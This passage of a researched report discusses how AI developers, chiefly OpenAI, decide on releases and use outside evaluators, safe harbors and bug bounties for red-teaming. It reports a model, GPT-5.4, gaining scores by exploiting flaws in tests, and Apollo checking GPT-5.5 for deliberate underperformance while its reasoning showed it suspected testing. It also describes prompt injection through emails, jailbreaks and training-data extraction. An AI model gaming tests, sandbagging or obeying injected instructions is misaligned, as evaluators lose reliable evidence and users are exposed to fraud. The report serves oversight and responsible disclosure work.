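OpenAI was also under much more outside pressure. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and asked a court to stop it from releasing new models without external safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week. According to a report from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, a bill in Congress would require companies to be able to shut their models down, and in August the European Union had gained powers to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. In this position, OpenAI would have struggled to defend releasing a model that had failed the company's own standards.

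Other pressures favoured a release. OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day, and Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day of the cancellation. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported in August. Jackson doubts that the cancellation was a publicity stunt to make the model sound impressive, because many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous and investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

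Two decisions are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, especially since one concerned a personality update and the other a new flagship model. Measurements probably helped, because without them Jain's team would have had to argue from impressions, as the testers did in 2025. But management may have listened because of the lawsuit and the hearing. A decision to hold back a model for similar faults would be more convincing if OpenAI made it when it faced no lawsuit or hearing.

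### Who should be able to stop a release?

An internal veto would let a named member of the safety staff stop a release even if the product's managers wanted to go ahead. OpenAI's accounts of the two decisions do not mention such a veto. Microsoft's final security review came close because it was compulsory, but the reviewers had no clear power to refuse a release.

There are good reasons to leave the decision with product leaders. They are responsible for the benefits of a release as well as the harm, including the harm of leaving customers with an older and perhaps worse model. A safety officer with a veto gets blamed for releasing a bad model but seldom for holding back a good one, so she may block too many releases. If two people must agree, each can blame the other afterwards. And a product team that fears a veto may show the safety staff as little as possible, who would then lose the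 early knowledge that makes insiders useful.

A veto based on vague impressions could also be arbitrary. If testers could have stopped GPT-4o because it felt slightly off, they could have stopped many harmless updates for the same reason. OpenAI undid its mistake with GPT-4o within days. When a product's errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, quick withdrawal may be a reasonable substitute for a veto.

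The argument for giving safety staff a veto is that, when the evidence is mixed, the product leader would have to persuade them to approve the release. Without a veto, the release goes ahead unless they persuade the product leader, who has a launch date to meet and competitors to think about. Before the April 2025 update reached everyone, a veto would have forced someone to explain why experienced testers were uneasy. The update might still have gone out, since the person with the veto would have seen the same favourable scores.

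OpenAI already applies this principle to some of its internal work. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule doesn't guarantee a quick stop. In the incident of 20 September, the system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped. It is unclear whether that alert fell under this rule.

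A narrow veto would avoid many of the objections. The invoice company could agree months before release that its head of safety may stop the agent if it pays more than two forged invoices in a thousand or ever hides a payment from its owner. She could also delay the launch by a week because testers were uneasy, but after that she would need evidence. The chief executive could overrule her only in writing, with a copy to the directors. Product managers would still decide prices, features and tone, and everyone would know the standard before they were under pressure to meet a deadline.

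This arrangement suits products that can do irreversible damage, such as an agent that sends money. It protects safety staff from a product manager who wants to release quickly, but much less from the company as a whole, because a chief executive who can overrule the head of safety can usually also dismiss her. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to decide. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, because a company's rivals may not show the same restraint.

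## Outside reviewers called in before release: gpt-oss and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI has not mentioned any outside researcher examining the GPT-4o update before its release in April 2025. Over the next four months, it involved outsiders in two other releases. ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, can browse the web, run programs and read files in a user's connected accounts. The gpt-oss models, released on 5 August, are language models that anyone can download and modify. Government testers repeatedly attacked ChatGPT agent's safeguards while engineers repaired them. For gpt-oss, outsiders mainly checked how OpenAI had run its own tests.

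### Three ways to consult outsiders

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes independent evaluation, methodology review and expert probing.

In an independent evaluation, outsiders choose their own methods and reach their own conclusion about what a model can do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, evaluated ChatGPT agent this way. They used a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained to answer any request, because a refusal would have hidden whether the model knew the answer.

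SecureBio gave the agent ten hard biology questions that required a thorough literature search. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the result shows that the agent could do some things o3 could not, but not that it was better overall. The agent apparently changed during other tests. It began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long search, and its scores fell below o3's. Outside reviewers are less able than employees to find out why a product changed in the middle of a test.

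In expert probing, specialists try tasks from their own field and give their opinion of the model. OpenAI asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only agent and then fill out a survey. They rated its success at an average of about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would help people with laboratory experience most, although its mistakes could set somewhat experienced users back by months. They expected that beginners would still lack practical skills. A fixed set of questions can't easily measure this kind of help. But the experts had to imagine what a beginner would do with the answers, and people who know a subject well often misjudge what others find difficult.

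For gpt-oss, OpenAI chose a methodology review, in which outsiders check the developer's tests. It chose this because few organisations outside the large AI companies could have repeated the tests themselves.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI could not correct or withdraw gpt-oss once people had downloaded the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy could also train the model further until it stopped refusing harmful requests. OpenAI therefore had to test the most dangerous version an attacker could plausibly make, as well as the version it planned to release.

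OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to comply with harmful requests and to improve at biology and cybersecurity. They then assessed whether the trained model had reached "High" capability under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed this method. They received an early draft of the research paper, unpublished details of the training data, and results from an earlier trial on a different model, o4-mini. They could also question the researchers in a one-hour meeting. METR lists transcripts of the o4-mini tests as well, but not access to gpt-oss itself, so METR relied on OpenAI's description of its own work. SecureBio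 also tested the retrained model and found it less reliable than o3.

OpenAI considered only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, that either drew out more of the model's dangerous abilities or added tests, and that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model as a whole, and OpenAI did not ask it whether to release the weights. These limits gave the engineers a list they could finish before the release, but they also meant that a reviewer could not recommend another three months of work on the tests.

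METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent.

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Draw out more of the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Add tests | 6 | 2 |
| Add a safeguard | 1 | 0 |
| Supply other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

According to METR, OpenAI said in the model card that it had adopted nine recommendations, but the card doesn't give a figure for METR alone. OpenAI reports there that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations in total and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked urgent. These totals don't quite match METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, including six of the urgent ones, the other reviewers would have made only five, yet six of the urgent ones would have to be theirs. OpenAI may have merged some recommendations or labelled them differently.

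The difference between eight and nine probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI lists this recommendation as carried out, while METR considers it only partly addressed and leaves it out of the eight.

### A corrected test and an undisclosed pass mark

OpenAI adopted an urgent recommendation from METR to do more checks on whether scores on ProtocolQA were reliable. ProtocolQA is a set of 108 questions about laboratory procedures. Each question describes a published procedure with a serious mistake in it and the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. METR considered this test especially important because o3 had already beaten the experts in the other three biology evaluations, so an error in ProtocolQA could affect whether OpenAI classified a model as High.

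The scores had been too high, so OpenAI corrected the test and reran all the models. Figures in the ChatGPT agent card suggest how much such errors can matter. OpenAI had published a score of 43% for o3, just above the median of 42% for 19 scientists with doctorates. After more work to stop the model from finding answers instead of working them out, its score fell below the median. OpenAI had reported that lower figure before it released gpt-oss, so METR's review may not be the only reason for the correction.

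OpenAI also introduced a similar test based on procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and not put online. As METR had recommended, it trained the attacker's version of gpt-oss on procedures with deliberate mistakes. The changes from the review could move scores in either direction, since correcting the old test lowered them and the extra training could have raised them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model still fell short of High.

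METR also asked what a model would have to score to count as High, and why. OpenAI answered that it considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence together. METR asked again after the research paper came out, and OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. By October 2025, it had still not shown METR the figures, the reasons for them or the procedure for setting them.

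On ProtocolQA, the scientists' consensus score was 54%, higher than their median. A model that scores 43% passes the median but fails the consensus, so a company that chooses its threshold after seeing the result can choose the one that suits it. METR suggests that developers could update their thresholds regularly, as long as they show any new thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before testing starts.

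OpenAI has some reason not to rely on a fixed score. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as High capability because several small improvements since earlier models might have added up. A strict pass mark might have let the company release the agent with weaker safeguards. But without one, OpenAI could also excuse a bad result, and outsiders can't check whether it has while the thresholds remain secret. OpenAI could have reduced this problem without publishing the thresholds by sharing them with METR under METR's existing confidentiality agreement.

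That agreement also required METR to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it made one material edit, which it disclosed in a footnote. It had referred to differences between the published research paper and an earlier draft to explain how OpenAI had responded on the thresholds. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the reference.

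Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require outside assessors to get written approval before they publish. The excerpts define the company's confidential information to include the output of unreleased models and the terms of the contract. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result.

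### Repeated attacks on ChatGPT agent

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) started work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, two months before ChatGPT agent came out. Its testers attacked a prototype of the safeguards, OpenAI's engineers strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met roughly once a week through the release of GPT-5 in August, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

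The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Engineers changed the product in response to some, and OpenAI responded to others by changing how it enforced its rules or retraining the filters that check for dangerous content.

The second attack matters because a fix may stop only the example that exposed the problem. Suppose a tester shows the invoice company that its agent obeys an instruction hidden in an email, and the company adds a filter that blocks that email. The filter will pass the company's own check. Someone has to try again with different wording to find out whether it blocks this kind of attack or just the one message. METR, by contrast, judged OpenAI's response to its recommendations mainly by reading the published paper.

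UK AISI also had far more access than ordinary users. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, helpful-only models, internal policies on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also let the testers switch off individual safeguards to examine the others, and disabled the system that would have banned their accounts. This allowed them to find weaknesses quickly, but it also makes their success a poor measure of the danger from real attackers, who would have none of these advantages.

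OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. General attacks on the whole system still existed, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and would probably have alerted OpenAI.

The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), worked on the agent's security against hackers. It had early access to learn how the system was built, but ran its attacks on the product after release. CAISI found two new flaws that could, under certain circumstances, have let a sophisticated attacker control a user's session. Its testers at first thought that other protections made the flaws harmless, and only further analysis showed that they were wrong.

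OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of hearing about them, because the agent ran on OpenAI's own computers. Outside review before release mattered more for gpt-oss, which OpenAI could not recall if someone found a flaw later. Yet METR could only recommend changes that took 14 business days or less, while UK AISI had months with ChatGPT agent's safeguards.

The institutes confirm the collaboration but leave the details to OpenAI. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the institute received the in-depth access it needed, including unpublished tools and details of safeguards. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise refers readers to OpenAI's post. Two government bodies would probably not have endorsed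 a false account, but OpenAI chose what to include and doesn't say how many of the reported weaknesses it left unfixed.

This testing was voluntary. The American institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. NIST said the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both. By May 2026, it had also made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and had renegotiated the first two, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

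### From questions and answers to the weights

UK AISI could directly examine parts of the system that METR knew only from documents. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies outside auditors' access by how much of a system they can examine.

With black-box access, an auditor sends the model questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as how likely it was to choose each word. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's weights and internal calculations and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about the model, such as its training data, source code and the developer's own test results. METR's review of gpt-oss relied on this last kind.

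Casper and colleagues think black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Suppose the invoice agent pays a forged invoice only when the email contains an unusual combination of words, which happens in one of every 10,000 forgeries. A tester who sends 1,000 random forgeries has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). A fraudster who can send millions of emails will probably find the combination eventually.

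More access can make the search much shorter. If the tester can see probabilities, she may notice that one email raised the chance of "pay" from almost nothing to 5%, even though the agent still refused. She can then vary that email instead of starting again at random. With white-box access, she can calculate which changes to the input would raise that probability most.

A black-box tester also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If the invoice agent rejects a forgery, she doesn't know whether the model detected the fraud or a filter blocked the message before it reached the model. If it was the filter, the company might later replace it and lose its only protection. If the developer knows the test questions in advance, it can train the model to answer them well without correcting the underlying fault.

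With white-box access, outsiders could also train a model further to look for abilities it has but doesn't normally show. OpenAI itself did this with gpt-oss before releasing it. After the release, anyone with enough computing power could do the same, because the weights were public.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box testing, and argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. Such testing gives concrete evidence about the system being audited, works for any kind of model, and shows how the system would behave in practice. Auditors can also easily repeat the same question. This doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues, who want auditors to have black-box access and more. Three of Casper's co-authors work at Apollo Research, which would benefit from better access, but their technical objections can be judged separately from that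 interest.

### Three levels and 20 business days

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of external access, which combine access to the model with information about it and time to use both. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
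| Model | Questions and answers, a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning | Word probabilities, training on the evaluator's own data | Internal calculations, full access to the safety filters |
| Information | Outline of the training data, description of the safeguards | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests | Full internal reports and transcripts, detailed contents of the training data |
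| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They suggest the first level for minor updates and the second for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. The third could suit a large advance where the release decision depends on the evaluation. They connect the levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it precisely. This is their own reading, and they admit that the code allows others.

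Actual reviews don't fit neatly into these levels. METR saw transcripts of OpenAI's internal tests, a level 3 form of access, but its list of materials for gpt-oss doesn't include even level 1's black-box access. Charnock and colleagues allow such mixtures but don't think one kind of access can fully replace another. Someone who has read all the documents may still miss a fault that only examining the model would reveal, and a tester who has the weights but only three days to work can do little with them.

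Companies fall furthest short in the time they give outside reviewers. UK AISI and Apollo each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues also knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a model whose weights a company kept private. They relied on public information, so they may have missed confidential arrangements.

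### Why companies hold back

Companies have several reasons to limit access. A leak could reveal trade secrets or show attackers how the safeguards work. Even word probabilities can reveal something about a model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. By default, OpenAI gives assessors only models and information that it intends to make public or that are ready for use, and provides more when it thinks the evaluation requires it.

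Giving evaluators access also takes employees' time. UK AISI's work required special configurations and frequent meetings with OpenAI's technical staff, and a smaller developer might struggle to do the same for five evaluators at once. A long review can also delay a release. If the company keeps improving the model during those 20 days, the evaluators may test something quite different from the final version.

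While lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, Google argued more broadly that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the risks. An evaluator could run white-box tests through a connection that doesn't let her copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. Temporary accounts and records of what she opened would make misuse easier to detect, and a single contact person would save staff time. They believe companies could already offer level 2. The access OpenAI gave UK AISI supports this, since it included much of the sensitive safeguard information that companies worry about sharing. But UK AISI is part of a government, and a company may reasonably hesitate to trust a small nonprofit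 with the same material until the nonprofit has shown it can keep it secure.

The delay is harder to avoid, because a secure connection can't extend a four-day evaluation to 20 days. A company that wants a proper evaluation has to schedule it before announcing a release date.

### OpenAI's advice to evaluators

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that outside evaluators specify in each report what claim the test was meant to support, which version of the model and safeguards they tested, and which tools and how much computing power the model could use.

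These details can change a result considerably. In one of UK AISI's tests of hacking ability, models given ten times as much text to work with performed up to 59% better, and scores were still rising at the limit. Readers of a report that left out the limit would have underestimated the models.

OpenAI also asks evaluators to check whether test scores accurately reflect a model's abilities. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Its staff then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about six hours. Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score might stop its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected it was being tested. Apollo could report this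 only because OpenAI let it read that reasoning, which both Apollo and METR have been able to do since GPT-5.

The advice is sound, but most of it concerns what evaluators should do. It doesn't cover reporting how many days they had before release, what access they requested and didn't get, or what the developer removed from their text. METR's account of the gpt-oss review includes the time limit, the materials and the deletion. Without these details, readers would probably have trusted the review too much.

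## Uninvited researchers and AI products on sale

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the gpt-oss review. A researcher who subscribes to an AI product doesn't need the company's approval, but her tests may break the terms of service she accepted.

In March 2024, researchers published an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a product in good faith under stated rules. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reported more than 100 signatories on 7 March, including the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang and the journalist Julia Angwin. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, says over 350 people eventually signed. It also says that leading AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws,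 but almost a year later it thought few had done so.

### Account bans and legal threats

The letter came with a paper by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which explains what researchers feared. The companies' terms banned users from bypassing a model's safeguards or making it produce forbidden content. Companies wrote these rules to stop criminals, but a researcher testing whether a chatbot will help with fraud has to type much the same request as a fraudster.

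Some researchers had already lost their accounts. Longpre and his co-authors knew of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, and said that Midjourney, which sells an image generator, suspended researchers most often. It repeatedly closed the account of one co-author, the artist Reid Southen, without warning or explanation. Southen had alleged that its product produced visual plagiarism. Suspended users could lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and Midjourney blocked their credit cards and email addresses. The paper withholds the details of most other cases to protect the researchers, so readers can't check them.

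The danger of a lawsuit was less clear. An American anti-hacking law lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation, and a copyright law lets them sue people who get around technical locks. Security researchers had faced legal threats before. The paper's closest example in generative AI is a copyright suit by the New York Times, in which OpenAI responded by accusing the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT. A dispute between two large companies doesn't show that OpenAI would sue a doctoral student, but the student may not be able to afford a lawyer to assess her risk. Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

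According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers reacted by choosing less sensitive subjects, such as text instead of images, or by sharing their findings only with people they knew. Many studied Meta's Llama 2, which they could run on their own computers without an account. The paper's evidence comes from informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues. This evidence leaves out people who were too worried to do such research, so it may understate the effect.

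### What a safe harbor would promise

Several AI companies already had safe harbors for ordinary security research, such as looking for ways into other people's accounts. Most of these did not cover attempts to make a model produce hate speech or dangerous instructions. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide by themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and his co-authors want companies to protect research into any behaviour their usage policies forbid, and propose that companies make two promises.

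Under a legal safe harbor, the company promises not to sue researchers who follow its published rules. They must test only the permitted systems, avoid harming users or taking their data, report flaws promptly, and keep them confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Researchers don't have to ask permission first, but they may have to justify their conduct in court afterwards. The promise doesn't cover criminals who break the rules, and it can't protect anyone from criminal law. In some countries, generating certain images is a crime even in a test, and only governments could make an exception.

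Under a technical safe harbor, the company promises not to penalise researchers' accounts. This is harder because the company has to tell researchers from attackers while both are using the product. A university or nonprofit could vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse, but the company might choose only friendly institutions as partners. Alternatively, the company could keep suspending suspicious accounts but let researchers appeal, give reasons for its decisions and restore accounts it had closed unfairly. The paper favours having an independent body review these appeals.

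Suppose a researcher subscribes to the invoice agent, connects it to her own mailbox and bank account, and sends it forged invoices. The agent pays one of them, and the company's fraud filter closes her account. A legal safe harbor keeps the company from suing her, but with her account closed she can't find out how often the agent makes this mistake or check whether a repair works. She needs the technical safe harbor for that. If she had sent the forgeries to another customer, neither safe harbor would have covered her.

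Before the paper came out, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, although the authors still found the scope unclear.

### How researchers disclosed the ChatGPT training-data flaw

Language models learn from large collections of text and memorise some passages, which can include personal information. In July 2023, while working on something else, the researcher Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT sometimes behaved strangely. Three weeks later, his team found that some of its output matched long passages in a public dataset. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report recovering more than 10,000 pieces of training data from ChatGPT for about $200. In one case the model gave out a real email address and phone number.

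The team sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August and discussed the attack with the company. The team published the paper on 28 November, 90 days later, according to the companion post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. It also sent drafts to the developers of the publicly available models in the study. The ChatGPT attack did not work on any other commercial model the team had tried, so only OpenAI needed to make an urgent repair. Other people had found the same odd behaviour in early August, so the secrecy was incomplete, but they hadn't realised that the model was repeating its training data.

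OpenAI's employees could look for this flaw much more easily than outsiders could. They could compare the model's output with the actual training data, whereas the outside researchers had to collect nine terabytes of public web text and search it for matches. But ChatGPT's training as a polite assistant had hidden the problem, so in standard tests the model appeared about 50 times more private than any earlier model. The researchers therefore recommend testing a model before and after this training, and then testing the finished product.

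Nasr and colleagues considered using capture-recapture, a method for counting fish, to estimate how much a model had memorised in total. They rejected it because a model produces some memorised passages much more readily than others, just as some software flaws are easier to find.

OpenAI blocked the attack, at least in its own product. When 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* tried it, ChatGPT refused the request. However, The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* apparently still got results from the same model through Microsoft's cloud service. If so, OpenAI's fix hadn't reached every place where customers could use the model.

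The team had warned that blocking one attack would not remove the flaw, because the memorised text was still in the model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later described two new attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and similar products.

This disclosure went smoothly, but the researchers were in an unusually strong position. Several worked at Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and others at well-known universities. OpenAI would have found it harder to ignore or threaten them than an unknown student with the same discovery.

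### Flaws that are a matter of degree

In an earlier example, the invoice agent's import function accepted supplier records from any machine. The fault was in one product and occurred every time, and a programmer could remove it by adding an identity check. Flaws in a language model often have none of these properties.

An AI agent might obey an instruction hidden in an email on some attempts and ignore it on others, so the company has to decide how often this must happen before it counts as a flaw. OpenAI's *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026) requires a reported way of hijacking an agent to work at least 50% of the time. There is some reason for this rule, since staff need to reproduce a flaw to check the report, and curl's experience shows how much time doubtful reports can waste. But if a hidden instruction to send money works 20% of the time, well below the threshold,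 a fraudster who sends ten such emails has about an 89% chance of getting at least one payment, assuming the attempts are independent (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89).

Chance also makes the threshold hard to apply. An attack that works exactly half the time has about a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten attempts. The researcher and the company could therefore test the same flaw honestly and disagree about whether it qualifies, so they should agree on a number of attempts.

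A flaw may also affect several developers, because models trained on similar data or built in similar ways often have the same weaknesses. As in the ChatGPT case, a developer may be able to block a particular attack without correcting what made it possible. The attack can still be worth reporting, because blocking it makes misuse a little harder.

### One report for every affected developer

In 2025, Longpre led another paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which made three proposals for reporting such flaws. Its more than 30 authors included some of the people who had found the ChatGPT flaw, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre said that people either emailed a developer and never heard what happened, or shamed it on social media, neither of which made sure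 that anyone fixed the problem.

The authors first propose a standard report, so that developers can reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. For the invoice agent, a useful report would give the version, the hidden text, and the number of attempts and successes. Second, they want disclosure programmes that cover all kinds of flaws, are open to anyone who follows the rules, and provide legal and technical safe harbors. Third, they want a central body to pass reports to every affected developer and keep a public record of how each developer responded.

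Such a body could also set a common publication date. If one company needed two weeks to block an attack and another needed three months, a researcher who published after the first repair would expose the second company's users. But if a dozen companies know about an unrepaired flaw, someone is more likely to leak it.

Researchers have since built a trial version of the reporting system, which Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They compared 12 existing systems and found that the systems collected different information and did not share reports. A careful researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms for a dozen organisations. The new system, FLARE-AI, has six required questions and up to 30 in all, and prepares one report for every recipient the reporter selects. If the flaw involves sexual images of children, it directs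 the reporter to the authorities, because even sending the evidence could be a crime.

Zhu and colleagues consulted companies including Anthropic and Google. By July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly from the system, so it had not yet solved the main problem.

### Should outside red teaming be compulsory?

Developers can ignore all of these proposals. In December 2023, NIST, the American standards institute, asked for public comments on guidelines it had to prepare under a presidential order, including guidelines on AI red teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) analysed the comments and found that technology companies and civil society groups disagreed about the role of outsiders.

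Google wanted NIST to keep its guidelines flexible and to require or recommend outside red teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible". Intel suggested starting with AI experts and professional red teamers and adding specialists in other subjects as needed, so that companies could control costs and set priorities. The Center for AI Safety wanted red teams to combine specialists with people experienced in breaking safeguards, and to represent a product's expected users. Mozilla called for independent audits and red teaming, and for tools to help outsiders do both. Civil society groups often wanted outsiders involved from the start of development, as a way of regulating companies.

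Google also wanted time to repair flaws before anyone reported them. It thought developers needed to publish a flaw only if users had to act, for instance by installing an update, or if an attacker had already used it against them. This is a poor rule for chatbots because the company runs the model on its own computers, so users rarely have anything to install. The ChatGPT training-data flaw could have stayed secret under this rule as long as no attacker had used it.

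Feffer and colleagues think the companies were avoiding responsibility, and they point out that Google didn't explain how to judge whether outside testing was feasible. They examined six red-teaming exercises from AI developers and a hacking conference. In some, members of the public spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task and concentrated on attacks that produced quick results. In two others, testing lasted six or seven months before release. A simple legal requirement for outside testing might therefore achieve little, because a company could satisfy it with a short exercise. The law would have to specify how much time and access testers get and who receives their findings.

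All six exercises revealed problems, but none led to the model being withheld. Feffer and his colleagues suggest that conflicts of interest may keep internal teams from ever recommending this, while outsiders who would recommend it usually can't enforce it. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is an exception to the claim about internal teams. Compulsory red teaming would do little for uninvited researchers, since companies would presumably choose and hire the testers.

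### Bounties, secrecy and jailbreaks in 2026

By 2026, researchers had more ways to report some flaws. OpenAI had rewarded 409 reports through its ordinary security bounty since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In March 2026, OpenAI added the safety bounty with the 50% rule. The safety bounty covers problems including hijacked agents, leaks of the company's confidential information and attempts to evade account restrictions. It excludes jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. OpenAI may also consider flaws outside the listed categories if they lead directly to harm and have a definite remedy, which a flaw in the model itself may well lack.

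OpenAI accepts some jailbreaks through a separate private programme. In July 2026, it raised the top reward for a universal jailbreak of its protections on biological weapons from $25,000 to $50,000 (*OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). A universal jailbreak is one that works across many harmful requests. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compares the companies' terms. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so both would benefit from better terms.

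| Where a researcher can report a jailbreak | Who may take part | Payment | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological weapons | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Up to $50,000 | None for findings covered by the agreement |
| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
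| Anthropic, hacking with its Fable 5 model | Anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |

The other large developers that Barton-Cooper and Gleave discuss, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and asks users to report bad answers inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. When they tried Google's form, they found no way to describe a method of attack and got no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI offers an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

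Companies have a good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret until they have blocked it, especially if it helps people make weapons. They may also fear lawsuits, because a written record of a known danger could help a victim prove negligence. Neither reason justifies keeping the problem from the public forever. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers keep the exact prompts and outputs confidential but be free to describe the problem in general terms once it is fixed or a deadline passes. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers.

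Anthropic already allows much of this for hacking with Fable 5. It opened that programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over its hacking abilities, so it had a strong reason to show it took reports seriously. Its stricter terms for weapons require researchers to get the company's consent to publish, which would probably have prevented a disclosure like the one about ChatGPT's training data.

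The safe harbors also remain uncertain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that testing for harmful output still violates companies' usage policies, and that existing protections may not apply because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. A researcher who turns down a non-disclosure agreement keeps her right to publish but may still risk losing her account, much as researchers did in 2024.

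## Outside evaluators with employee-level access: METR at Anthropic

Outside researchers who test a product usually can't see how the company trained it or whether staff followed the company's safety rules. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let a few outsiders see both.

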